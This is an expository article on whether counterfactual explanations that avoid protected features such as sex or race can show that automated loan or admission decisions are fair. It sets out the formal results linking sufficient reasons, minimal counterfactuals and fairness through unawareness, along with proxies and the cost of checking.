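# Fairness of counterfactual explanations: whether an explanation that avoids protected features makes the decision fair

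## Counterfactual explanations and the proposal that they can be fair

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different about a person for an automated decision to go the other way. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea this form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, written while lawyers were disputing whether European data protection law gave people a right to any explanation. Computer scientists have since written many programs, known as explainers, that produce these explanations.

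Some of these researchers also call a counterfactual explanation fair if it mentions no protected feature, such as sex or race, and unfair otherwise. They hold that the fairness of explanations can help to determine whether the decisions are fair. Whether that inference is sound depends on what "fair" means for explanations and for decisions, and on how an explainer picks one counterfactual when several are valid.

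### How a program finds a counterfactual

The system that makes the decision is a classifier, a function that takes facts about a person (the features) and returns one of a few classes. For a loan, the features might include income, savings, employment, age and sex, and the classes are "grant" and "refuse". Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A training algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers (the weights) until the outputs match past cases well enough. Even a small neural network has hundreds of weights, and nobody can work out the reason for a decision by reading them.

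The search for a counterfactual leaves the weights alone. It starts from the applicant's features, *x*, and a desired output, *y′*, and looks for a made-up input *x′* that gets the desired output while staying as near to *x* as possible. Wachter and colleagues write this as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where *f* is the classifier and *d* a measure of distance. The first term is large when *x′* misses the desired output, the second when *x′* has strayed far from the applicant, and λ settles how much a miss counts against a detour. In practice the program solves for *x′*, raises λ, and solves again until *f*(*x′*) is close enough to *y′*. Such a search can stall at a point that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The runners-up can serve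 as alternative counterfactuals.

For the distance they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The sum runs over the features. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of a feature's values from their median in the data. Dividing by it puts features such as income and age on a common scale. Absolute differences, unlike squared ones, favour solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to describe in a sentence.

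A test on American law students shows how much counterfactuals depend on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score in the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the program returned races of 0.3 and −0.4, on a scale where 0 stood for white and 1 for Black. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it still returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student. With the weighted distance above, all five counterfactuals changed the exam score but not the grade-point average, and two also changed race.

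Explainers differ mainly in how they define closeness. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) compares existing methods and shows that some minimise a distance, while others minimise the number of features that change. One version uses no distance and defines a minimal counterfactual as a set of features whose change can alter the decision, when changing only part of the set cannot. If a raise alone would secure the loan, then "a raise and a longer job history" is not minimal. An applicant may have several minimal counterfactuals, and the definition does not rank them.

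### Protected features, and "why" against "why not"

A protected feature is one that, for legal or ethical reasons, should not drive the decision. Sex and race are the standard examples, and age, religion and nationality are often included. The list comes from outside the mathematics, and *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes it as given for each problem. Protected features still often stay in the data. *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting them can make a dataset inconsistent, with records that look identical but have different outcomes.

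Amgoud and Cooper separate explanations that answer "why" from those that answer "why not". Alice is not eligible for a loan because her income is 20,000 dollars: that answers "why". Had it been 35,000 dollars, she would have been eligible: that answers "why not", and it is a counterfactual. The formal version of a "why" answer is a sufficient reason, a smallest set of the person's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Other names for it are abductive explanation and prime-implicant explanation. (Readers who turn to Amgoud and Cooper should know that they use "sufficient reason" for a type of counterfactual instead.)

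Ignatiev and colleagues imagine a bank whose model refuses all unemployed applicants and all women. It therefore refuses unemployed men, unemployed women and employed women, and the explanations for each group are easy to work out by hand.

| Refused applicant | Sufficient reasons ("why") | Minimal counterfactual ("why not") |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed man | unemployed | have a job |
| Employed woman | woman | be a man |
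| Unemployed woman | unemployed; or woman | have a job and be a man |

Ignatiev and colleagues remark that both the bank and the unemployed woman have a case. The bank can argue that it would have refused a man in her position, and she can reply that being a woman was enough for a refusal. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define two standards. A decision is existentially fair if at least one of its sufficient reasons is free of protected features, and universally fair if all of them are. Her refusal is existentially fair but not universally fair. Her only minimal counterfactual mentions sex, because a job alone would not get her the loan. The unemployed man gets an explanation with no protected feature in it, even though the bank lends to no woman.

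### The proposal and its sources

Amgoud and Cooper mainly study which axioms an explainer can satisfy together. They set out nine, prove that several combinations are impossible, and derive five types of counterfactual from combinations that remain. Their review of earlier work lists fairness among the properties that might be used to pick out reasonable counterfactuals, along with a small number of changes, closeness to the original case, realistic values and features that a person can act on. They write that "A counterfactual is fair if it does not refer to protected features", and add that the fairness of explanations is linked to that of decisions, since "the former can be used to evaluate the latter". They prove nothing about this property and leave the study of explainers that satisfy it to future work.

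For the definition they cite two papers, and neither contains it.

Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness as a property of decisions, without reference to explanations. A predictor is counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would have had the same distribution had their race or sex been different, with the effects of that difference on their other features followed through a causal model. Wachter and colleagues pointed out in the same year (Chris Russell is an author of both papers) that counterfactual explanations work in the opposite direction. A counterfactual explanation starts from a different decision and identifies which features would have to change to produce it, whereas counterfactual fairness changes the protected attribute and requires the decision to stay the same.

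The other citation is to *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* by von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), who do study what refused people should do next. They define recourse as the actions by which a person could obtain a better decision, and call it fair when its cost is equal. Groups must have the same average cost, and an individual's cost must be what it would have been had she belonged to a different group. Fairness in this sense doesn't depend on which actions are recommended. In their case study on Adult, a standard dataset drawn from the US census, they treated sex, age, nationality and marital status as things nobody can act on, so no recommended action could touch a protected feature. Every recommendation was therefore fair by the definition that cites their paper, but they still found discrimination in the costs.

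Amgoud and Cooper cite a paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, including Martin Cooper, for using explanations to evaluate decisions. That paper is a clearer precedent for the idea of protected-free content, since it calls an explanation fair if it uses no protected feature. However, its explanations are sufficient reasons rather than counterfactuals. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, have since extended the idea to decisions, so that a decision counts as fair if it has a sufficient reason that contains no protected feature. They require the reasoning to respect constraints between features, because such constraints can hide a dependence on a protected feature.

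Moving the definition from "why" to "why not" can change whether a decision has a fair explanation. The decision to refuse the unemployed woman has one if judged by sufficient reasons, since her unemployment was enough for the refusal, but none if judged by her counterfactual. Anyone who evaluates decisions by their explanations therefore has to say which kind of explanation they mean, and applying a result about one kind to the other requires a further argument.

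### Four meanings of "fair"

Reading an explanation is enough to check whether it mentions protected features. Other writers use "fair explanation" for properties that one can detect only by comparing people.

One sense, used by von Kügelgen and colleagues, is that refused members of each group should need equally large changes, on average, to be accepted. This can fail even when the classifier treats the groups alike by the usual measures. For example, if incomes are more spread out in one group, its refused members will on average be further below the threshold and so need a larger increase. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) describes a method for a closely related kind of fairness, in which the complexity of counterfactuals does not differ significantly between protected groups.

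Another is that similar people should get similar explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, make this the master definition:

$$P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\mathrm{rel}}=x_{\mathrm{rel}},A=a)=P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\mathrm{rel}}=x_{\mathrm{rel}},A=b)$$

Here *E*(*X*) is the explanation, *X*<sub>rel</sub> is the set of task-relevant features, and *A* is the protected attribute. Among people with the same relevant features, the distribution of explanations should not depend on group. Their example is a pair of loan applicants who differ only in group. Both get the loan, but the explanations show that debts count more heavily against one applicant and income counts more in favour of the other. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) applies the same idea to credit decisions by matching applicants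 from different groups on merit and checking whether their explanations agree. Explanations that avoid protected features can still fail this test, for example if one of two matched applicants needs £2,000 more income and the other needs £10,000 more.

The explanations are supposed to help evaluate whether the decision itself is fair. Ignatiev and colleagues use the criterion of fairness through unawareness, which requires that two people who differ only in protected features get the same decision. For any values *u* of the unprotected features and any two settings *v* and *w* of the protected ones, the classifier must satisfy *f*(*u*, *v*) = *f*(*u*, *w*). A decision is biased if it would change when only protected features changed, and a classifier is biased if it makes at least one such decision. Kusner and colleagues object that an unprotected feature can act as a proxy, carrying much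 the same information as the protected one. They also list several rival criteria, some of which compare rates of favourable decisions between groups.

The unemployed man and the unemployed woman at the imaginary bank show how much these meanings differ. Neither refusal is a biased decision, since the bank would have refused each applicant even if they had been the other sex. But her explanation names a protected feature and his does not, so the two applicants get different explanations although both are unemployed. He can look for a job, but nothing she can do will get her the loan. Popoola and Sheppard list the fairness of the model among the things that fair explanations cannot guarantee.

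### The warning of 2017

In the paper that introduced counterfactual explanations, Wachter and colleagues argue that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, then that person's treatment depends on race. But they say that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways in which a decision depends on the facts.

The permitted direction follows from the search for the nearest input. Suppose the nearest counterfactual for a student changes both exam score and race. Restoring the student's true race gives an input that is closer to the student. If that input also reached the target, the search would have returned it instead, so it must not reach the target. The classifier therefore gives different outputs for two inputs that differ only in race. This argument requires that the search found the nearest input, which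 random restarts make more likely but don't guarantee. It also doesn't show whether changing race alone would have changed the student's own prediction. For example, the unemployed woman's counterfactual correctly reveals a rule against women, but she would also have been refused as a man.

The law school results show that an explanation can leave out race even when the model depends on it. Two of the five students were Black, with predictions well below average. For one of them the explanation began "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'", and for the other it had the same form with a score of 35.8. The explanation for a white student whose prediction was also below average came from the same network but changed only the LSAT score, from 18.3 to 34.9. The network lowered predictions for Black students, so changing this student's race to Black would not have helped raise the prediction.

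The same thing can happen to the person the bias hurts. Suppose a bank requires an income of £35,000 from men and £45,000 from women, and refuses a woman who earns £40,000. She would have got the loan if she were a man or if she earned £5,000 more. Each change is a minimal counterfactual. An explainer will return the change in income if its distance function assigns a large distance to a change of sex, or if its designers have excluded changes of sex because nobody can act on them. The explanation then mentions no protected feature, even though the decision is biased.

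Wachter and colleagues doubted that individual explanations were a good way to police fairness, and expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias. They also cited work by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which relying mostly on features that people believed to be fair made the algorithm slightly more racist and reduced its accuracy. Even proof that race influenced a decision is not yet proof of illegal discrimination, since there may be a justification for using a protected attribute.

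### Why the proposal appeals all the same

Part of the proposal's appeal comes from counterfactual explanations in general. They don't require anyone to explain a function with millions of parameters, and a bank can give them without disclosing its model. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, and a single sentence about income can do all three. Amgoud and Cooper add the psychologist Ruth Byrne's finding that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how to reach a better outcome. If companies are going to give these explanations anyway, it is tempting to use them to check fairness too.

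The check would also be easy, since it only requires reading the explanation to see whether it mentions a protected feature. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model of how race or sex affects everything else, which is hard to build accurately. Comparisons between groups need data about many people, which a refused applicant does not have. The check also concerns the applicant's own case, and Ignatiev and colleagues observe that an individual is probably more interested in the decision about herself than in the fairness of the model as a whole.

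Researchers also hope that other kinds of explanation can support fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024) reviewed 175 scientific articles and found seven recurring claims about what explanations do for fairness, each of which needs caveats. For counterfactuals, the hope has some support. A counterfactual that names a protected feature is evidence that the feature influenced the decision, a point conceded in the 2017 warning. Ignatiev and colleagues also proved that a classifier satisfies fairness through unawareness exactly when no sufficient reason for any possible decision contains a protected feature.

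## What can be proved about fair explanations and fair decisions

Ignatiev and colleagues proved an equivalence between unawareness and reasons that avoid protected features. This is one of several exact results about explanations and bias, all of which concern sufficient reasons, the kind that explain why a decision was made. Counterfactuals explain why a different decision was not made, so they need one further theorem, which changes what an explanation that avoids protected features proves.

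The proofs assume that each feature has a finite list of possible values, with quantities such as income divided into bands. They also assume that every combination of values is possible, whether the features are protected or unprotected. Real data break this second assumption. For example, someone without a job can't be on maternity leave from it. Cooper and Bousdira show that constraints between protected and unprotected features can make some of the equivalences fail.

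### When a decision is biased

Darwiche and Hirth (2020) proved that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature (*On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Theorem 4).

Suppose first that some sufficient reason for the decision contains no protected feature. Anyone with the same unprotected features as the applicant also satisfies that reason, and so gets the same decision. Changing only the applicant's protected features therefore can't change the decision, so the decision is unbiased.

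Now suppose the decision is unbiased. The applicant's unprotected values together then guarantee the decision, whatever the protected values are. We can delete unprotected values one at a time until no more can be deleted without losing the guarantee. The remaining values form a sufficient reason, which contains no protected feature because we started with only unprotected values.

An unbiased decision is therefore the same thing as an existentially fair one, and a single protected-free reason is enough to prove it.

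The example that Darwiche and Hirth use is a college that admits applicants with good grades, provided that they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Sex and hometown are protected. The rule for admission is

$$G \wedge (E \vee M \vee R)$$

where *G* stands for good grades, *E* for passing the exam, *M* for being male and *R* for a rich hometown.

Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and comes from a rich town. The college admits him, and the decision has two sufficient reasons: his grades together with his sex, and his grades together with his hometown. Each reason contains a protected feature, so the decision is biased. Nancy has the same grades and exam result, but she is neither male nor from a rich town, and the college rejects her.

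A test for bias would miss the bias in Bob's admission unless it changed both his sex and his hometown together, because his two reasons contain different protected features. His hometown would still get him in if he were a woman, and his sex would still get him in if he came from an ordinary town.

### When a classifier is biased

Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. The two sufficient reasons for her admission are her grades plus her exam result, and her grades plus her hometown. The first contains no protected feature. Anyone with her grades and exam result would get in, so her admission is unbiased. But the second includes her hometown, which is protected, and that is enough to show that the classifier is biased.

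By Theorem 5 of Darwiche and Hirth, a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. One direction follows from Theorem 4, because every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and every sufficient reason for a biased decision contains a protected feature.

For the other direction, suppose that a sufficient reason *S* for an outcome *c* includes some protected values. A sufficient reason is minimal, so without these values *S* no longer guarantees *c*. Some possible person therefore has the rest of *S* but gets a different outcome. If we give that person the protected values in *S* and change nothing else, the new record contains all of *S*, so its outcome is *c*. The two records differ only in protected features but have different outcomes, so the classifier is biased.

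Removing the hometown from Lisa's second reason leaves only good grades. Nancy also has good grades, but the college refuses her. If Nancy came from a rich hometown, her record would be the same as that of Heather, another applicant in the example, whom the college admits. The proof needs every combination of values to be possible because it gives one person's protected values to another.

Ignatiev and colleagues state the same theorem for the absence of bias in their Proposition 2: a model satisfies unawareness exactly when all its decisions are universally fair.

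For a single decision, existential fairness is a weaker standard than universal fairness. Lisa's admission is existentially fair but not universally fair. Cooper and Bousdira proved that the two standards coincide for a whole classifier when no constraints link protected and unprotected features. If every decision has at least one reason without protected features, then no decision is biased, so the classifier is unbiased. By Theorem 5, it follows that no reason for any decision contains a protected feature.

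Changing one protected feature at a time doesn't reveal the bias in Bob's case, but it does when the test covers a whole classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that if changing several protected features alters an outcome, then changing them one after another must alter it at some step. Changing the sex in Bob's record gives Heather's record and the same outcome. Changing the hometown in Heather's record then gives Nancy's record and a different outcome. A test that covers everyone will therefore find the bias when it changes Heather's hometown.

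### From reasons to counterfactuals

None of this yet applies to counterfactuals. The link comes from a different team with the same first author. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the sufficient reasons for a decision determine its minimal counterfactuals, and the other way round. (They use the name "contrastive explanation" for a minimal counterfactual, given as a set of features without the new values.)

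A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal counterfactuals of a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues derive this duality from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults, and later papers such as *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) treat it as a standard tool for listing explanations.

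It can also be proved directly. Suppose that only the features in some set *Y* may change. If a sufficient reason lies wholly outside *Y*, it stays fixed and guarantees the original outcome. If *Y* hits every sufficient reason, meaning that it contains at least one feature from each, then the values outside *Y* include no complete reason. They cannot guarantee the outcome, so some change within *Y* will alter it. Changing a set of features can therefore alter the decision exactly when the set hits every sufficient reason, and the minimal counterfactuals are the sets that no longer do so if any feature is removed. In the other direction, a set of values guarantees the outcome exactly when it hits every minimal counterfactual.

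For the college, the duality gives these results:

| Applicant | Outcome | Sufficient reasons | Minimal counterfactuals | Biased decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | admitted | grades and sex; grades and hometown | grades; sex and hometown | yes |
| Lisa | admitted | grades and exam; grades and hometown | grades; exam and hometown | no |
| Heather | admitted | grades and hometown | grades; hometown | yes |
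| Nancy | refused | exam, sex and hometown | exam; sex; hometown | yes |

Nancy would have got in if she had passed the exam. That counterfactual is true and minimal, and it mentions no protected feature. But the decision is biased, because she would also have got in if she had been a man or had come from a rich town.

The duality also translates general statements about protected features. For a classifier that can return more than one outcome, the first two columns of each row below are equivalent:

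| Minimal counterfactuals of a decision | Sufficient reasons for it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is protected-free | None consists only of protected features | Protected values alone do not settle the outcome |
| None consists only of protected features | At least one is protected-free | The decision is unbiased |
| All are protected-free | All are protected-free | The decision is universally fair |
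| At least one contains a protected feature | At least one contains a protected feature | The classifier is biased |

"At least one is protected-free" appears in both of the first two rows, but in different columns. A decision is unbiased if at least one of its sufficient reasons is protected-free. A protected-free counterfactual shows only that the applicant could have got a different outcome without changing any protected feature, which is also true under many discriminatory rules. It is true of Nancy under the college's rule because she could have passed the exam.

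The third row holds because a minimal hitting set contains only features that occur in the sets it hits. The features that occur in a decision's reasons are therefore exactly those that occur in its counterfactuals, so a protected feature missing from all the reasons is also missing from all the counterfactuals, and vice versa.

The last row also follows from the argument behind the 2017 warning, with minimality in place of distance. If a minimal change alters protected features, restoring their original values leaves only part of that change, which cannot alter the decision.

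So a demanding version of the proposal is correct. A classifier satisfies unawareness exactly when no minimal counterfactual for any possible decision includes a protected feature. Anyone who has the full list of minimal counterfactuals for one decision can also tell whether that decision is biased, by checking whether any counterfactual on the list consists only of protected features. An applicant who receives a single counterfactual can't make this check.

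An example from Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, shows how much depends on which counterfactual the applicant gets. Luna passed an entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich town and has applied before. A classifier with a more complicated rule admits her. There are four sufficient reasons, and all of them include her hometown, so the decision is biased. She also has four minimal counterfactuals:

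- a different hometown
- a failed exam and worse grades
- a failed exam and no work experience
- a first application, worse grades and no work experience

Three of the four mention no protected feature. An explainer that picked one at random would miss the bias three times out of four.

Decisions by trained classifiers can have far more counterfactuals to choose from. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues listed every explanation for the decisions of tree-based models on six public datasets. A decision had about 12 minimal counterfactuals on average in the Adult census data, and about 67 in a set of German credit records. Producing the full list took an average of 0.1 to 17 seconds per person, depending on the dataset, so examining every explanation is feasible for models of this size.

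Any test of bias that relies on seeing every sufficient reason needs a complete list, but Darwiche and Hirth warn that some algorithms skip sufficient reasons that are logically redundant. People can miss reasons too. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for anything long, and "read" for a short item if the thread is new, or if the thread is a follow-up and the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, they give "short and new" as the only sufficient reason. But "short and by a known author" is also sufficient, since the tree predicts "read" for such an item whether the thread is new or not. If the newness of the thread were a protected feature, overlooking that reason would make an unbiased decision look biased.

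The duality holds for counterfactuals that change the decision to any other outcome, but Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues note that it does not hold for those aimed at one particular outcome. The two kinds are the same when the only outcomes are "grant" and "refuse". But suppose a bank can refuse a loan, offer one at high interest or offer one on standard terms, and it refuses a woman who would have been offered the high-interest loan if she were a man. The bank's decision is biased, yet an explanation of how she could have got the standard loan might not mention sex, because being a man would not have got her that loan either. Darwiche and Ji handle such questions by merging all outcomes except the desired one. The duality then applies again, but any conclusion about bias concerns only access to that outcome.

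A minimal counterfactual in this sense identifies which features must change but not what they must change to. Darwiche and Ji describe an applicant with a medium grade average who failed both an essay and an interview. The applicant would get in with a pass in the essay and a high average, but not with a pass in the essay and a low average, although the same two features change in both cases. Amgoud and Cooper object that sets which guarantee only that some change will work "are of no use to a human user". Because the new value matters, an auditor checking a protected feature with more than two values, such as race, has to try every alternative before calling a decision unbiased.

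### Two rules for an unemployed woman

A biased decision can have a protected-free counterfactual even when only two features are involved. Suppose a bank refuses loans to unemployed women and accepts everyone else. The only sufficient reason for refusing an unemployed woman is the combination of the two facts, so she has two minimal counterfactuals, having a job and being a man. The bank can tell her "had you been employed, you would have got the loan", which is true, minimal and protected-free. But the decision is still biased, because the bank accepts unemployed men.

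Ignatiev and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses anyone who is unemployed or a woman. An unemployed woman's only minimal counterfactual changes both her employment and her sex, so she has no protected-free counterfactual. But her unemployment is a protected-free sufficient reason for the refusal, so by Theorem 4 the decision is unbiased.

A protected-free counterfactual is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased decision. Judging these two refusals by whether the bank's counterfactual mentions sex gets both wrong. Requiring all minimal counterfactuals to be protected-free would reveal the bias under the "and" rule, where one of them is "be a man", but would still wrongly label the unbiased refusal under the "or" rule as biased. Checking whether at least one minimal counterfactual consists only of protected features gets both right.

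It is less clear that the "or" rule treats her fairly. The theorems support both sides of her dispute with the bank. The bank says it would have refused a man in her position, which makes the decision unbiased by definition. She says that being a woman was enough for a refusal, which proves by Theorem 5 that the classifier is biased. Her sex was enough for a refusal but made no difference to the outcome, because the other fact would also have been enough on its own.

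If she complains that the bank refused her a loan because of her sex, the bank is right that it did not. But this defence holds only while she is out of work. If she finds a job and applies again, the bank will still refuse her, her sex will be the only sufficient reason, and the decision will be biased. The bank also cannot defend its treatment of all applicants this way. If every decision had a sufficient reason without protected features, the classifier would be unbiased, and being a woman could not be a sufficient reason for refusing anyone. Her reading is therefore a better guide to the bank's rule than the bank's own.

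### The cost of checking

Anyone who can run the classifier can check a single decision for bias without an explanation. They keep the applicant's unprotected values fixed, try every other combination of protected values and see whether the outcome changes. With two sexes and five racial categories, this takes nine extra runs. A refused applicant usually can't run the classifier, so she has to rely on what the bank tells her.

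The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of protected features, so Ignatiev and colleagues analyse how hard the checks are in general. They consider two questions about a single decision.

The first question is whether the decision has at least one reason that uses no protected features. By Theorem 4, this is equivalent to asking whether the decision is unbiased. The problem is in co-NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proof that the answer is "no". Here, the proof is a set of values for the protected features that would have changed the outcome.

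The second question is whether all its reasons are protected-free. Ignatiev and colleagues place this in a class called Π₂ᵖ, which contains co-NP and which computer scientists generally believe to be larger. To prove that the answer is "no", someone would have to present a reason that contains a protected feature. Verifying that it is a reason means showing that it guarantees the outcome for everyone who shares it, and there is no obvious quick way to do that. Ignatiev and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the problem is as hard as any in Π₂ᵖ.

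Checking the whole model may be easier than checking one decision. By Proposition 2, all decisions are universally fair exactly when the model satisfies unawareness. Two records that differ only in protected features but have different outcomes prove that the model violates unawareness, so checking the whole model is in co-NP. Ignatiev and colleagues call the result "somewhat counter-intuitive". It is possible because bias elsewhere in the model does not settle whether a particular decision is fair. For example, the college refuses a man with bad grades only because of his grades, so his refusal is universally fair even though the classifier is biased.

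Cooper and Bousdira proved that testing a classifier for unawareness is also co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class co-NP. SAT solvers, programs that look for ways to satisfy a logical formula, can often handle such problems in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues used related software to test trained models.

Darwiche and Hirth take another route. They start from a classifier in the form of a logical circuit whose structure makes many questions easy to answer. From the circuit they compute the "complete reason" for a decision, a formula that joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". The time this takes is proportional to the size of the circuit, even if there are exponentially many reasons. To test the decision for bias, they replace every unprotected value in the formula with "true" and check whether the result is true in all cases. Bob's complete reason is

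$$G \wedge (M \vee R)$$

which reduces to *M* ∨ *R*. That is false for a woman from an ordinary town, so his admission is biased. Lisa's is

$$G \wedge (E \vee R)$$

which reduces to "true", so hers is not.

Finding a counterfactual is no easier than testing a decision for bias directly. Amgoud and Cooper prove that for a classifier given as an arbitrary logical formula, finding even one minimal counterfactual is NP-hard. Their upper bound for this task is one call to a SAT solver per feature, whereas a single call can determine whether the decision is biased. A bank that can compute counterfactuals for its applicants could therefore test its decisions directly.

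### The case for unawareness and its limit

All these theorems measure bias by unawareness. Ignatiev and colleagues defend that choice with a theorem about datasets. By the standard of unawareness, a dataset is biased if it contains two records that have the same unprotected values, different protected values and different outcomes. They consider what any yes-or-no criterion for bias in a dataset ought to satisfy, and propose five conditions:

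- **Coding independence:** renaming values or outcomes makes no difference, and neither does merging two protected features or two unprotected ones.
- **Lack of arbitrariness:** a dataset is not biased if everyone in it has the same protected values. Data about people of one race cannot show racial bias.
- **Monotonicity:** deleting unprotected features cannot make a biased dataset unbiased.
- **Simplicity:** if a dataset is biased, two of its records are enough to prove it.
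- **Discernment:** the criterion classes at least one dataset as biased. It also classes at least one as unbiased that contains both different outcomes and different protected values.

By Proposition 6, unawareness is the only criterion that meets all five conditions. The proof merges all the unprotected features into one and all the protected features into another. Coding independence allows this merging and also implies that the criterion can depend only on whether values are the same or different. Simplicity then reduces the problem to deciding which pairs of records with different outcomes count as proof of bias.

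The ban on arbitrariness requires the two records to have different protected values. Suppose that a pair could count as proof of bias even if its unprotected values also differed. Deleting the unprotected features would remove that difference, and by monotonicity the pair would still count. Any two records with different protected values and different outcomes would then prove bias. Every dataset that contains both different protected values and different outcomes has such a pair. (If two records have different protected values but the same outcome, any record with another outcome must differ from at least one of them in its protected value.) The criterion would therefore fail the condition of discernment. Only pairs that match on unprotected values and differ on protected ones can count, so the criterion must be unawareness.

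The theorem depends largely on the simplicity condition, which excludes every statistical criterion from the start because one cannot tell from two records that a bank refuses women more often than men. Ignatiev and colleagues accept that the condition is restrictive and justify it only in the context of explainable AI. They also argue that frequencies in a dataset can mislead, for example if a teacher chose the records to cover extreme cases. The theorem is a good reason to prefer unawareness to other criteria that compare two records at a time, but not to criteria that compare groups.

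It also seems reasonable to require that adding an irrelevant unprotected feature, such as shoe size in a loan decision, not change whether a dataset is biased. Proposition 7 states that no criterion can satisfy this condition together with the other five. Unawareness is the only criterion that satisfies the other five, and it fails this one. With enough irrelevant features, no two records have the same unprotected values, so no pair can prove bias.

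Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a bank that stores its clients' account numbers. If the account number counts as an unprotected feature, no two clients have the same unprotected values, so any model satisfies unawareness.

That conclusion depends on comparing only real clients. If every combination of values is possible, an auditor can copy a woman's record, change only the sex to male, and run the classifier on it. This would expose a rule that refuses anyone recorded as female, but not a rule that refuses every account number on a list of the bank's female clients. Under the second rule, changing the sex on a record would make no difference, so the bank would satisfy unawareness while refusing every woman.

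## Theory of protected information carried by other features

A list of women's account numbers identifies customers' sex exactly, and a bank has no legitimate use for it. Most proxies are less exact, and lenders often have a defensible reason to use them.

### A penalty for part-time work

Suppose a bank scores applicants by taking their income in thousands of pounds and subtracting 10 if they work part-time. It lends to anyone who scores at least 30. A hundred women and a hundred men apply, all earning £35,000. The 60 women and 20 men who work part-time score 25, so the bank refuses them. The full-time workers score 35, so the bank lends to 40 women and 80 men.

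No explanation of these decisions can mention sex, because sex is not in the formula. A refused applicant has two minimal counterfactuals, full-time work and a higher income (£40,000 would be enough). Changing the sex on a record never changes the outcome, so the bank satisfies unawareness and all its decisions are universally fair. But women make up half of the applicants and three quarters of the part-time workers, so the penalty for part-time work falls mostly on them.

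Calling the bank's penalty for part-time work unfair requires a further premise. One possible premise is that the bank should approve women and men at the same rate, a standard known as demographic parity. Another is that working hours don't help predict repayment once income is known, so the penalty has no purpose. A third is that women work part-time more often because they do more than their share of childcare, and that a lender should not disadvantage them further for it.

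The bank can reply that working hours are a legitimate ground for refusal. If part-time jobs are less secure, part-time workers may miss more payments than full-time workers on the same income, and a man who works part-time gets the same refusal. Evidence that part-time workers do miss more payments would refute the claim that the penalty is pointless. Someone could still accept that the risk is real and object that the penalty disadvantages women because childcare is divided unfairly.

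The origin of the penalty matters too. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how a model can acquire a proxy that nobody used before. In their example, loan officers set interest rates by salary and race, and ignore the applicant's zip code:

$$y=\beta_0-x_1-z$$

Here β₀ is a base rate, *x*₁ is salary and *z* is race, coded so that white applicants pay less. If a developer deletes race from the data and trains a model on these rates, the model learns

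$$\hat y=\beta_0-x_1-r\,x_2$$

where *x*₂ is the zip code and *r* is its correlation with race (with both on a standard scale). The stronger the correlation, the more of the effect of race moves to the zip code.

The bank's penalty could have arisen in the same way. Suppose its loan officers used to take 24 points off every woman's score and ignored working hours. Part-time workers, three quarters of whom are women, then lost 18 points on average, while full-time workers, a third of whom are women, lost 8. A model trained on these scores without sex as an input would learn to score part-time workers 10 points lower than full-time ones. A bank whose part-time customers really were a worse risk might arrive at the same 10-point penalty, and its explanations would be identical.

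Grabowicz and colleagues propose training the model with the protected feature included, then removing that feature's influence without changing the influence of the others. For the bank with the prejudiced loan officers, the full model would attribute the whole difference to sex, and removing sex would leave no penalty for part-time work. If part-time workers really were a worse risk, both the penalty and the gap between women and men would remain.

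### When one feature rules out another

Sex and working hours are only statistically correlated. Cooper and Bousdira study features linked by logic or law, so that some combinations of values cannot occur.

The usual way to prove that a decision is biased is to find a witness, a possible person who differs from the applicant only in protected features and gets a different outcome. Logical links between protected features and other features can rule out every witness. Suppose a firm pays a bonus only to men, and by law only women can take three months of parental leave. For a woman who has taken this leave, a witness would have to be a man who has also taken it, which the law makes impossible. Changing only her sex therefore cannot show that the firm's decision to deny her the bonus is biased, even though the firm denies it to all women.

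Her only minimal counterfactual is to be a man who has not taken the leave, which changes one protected and one unprotected feature. The test for unconstrained features would clear the firm, because it looks for a minimal counterfactual that changes only protected features.

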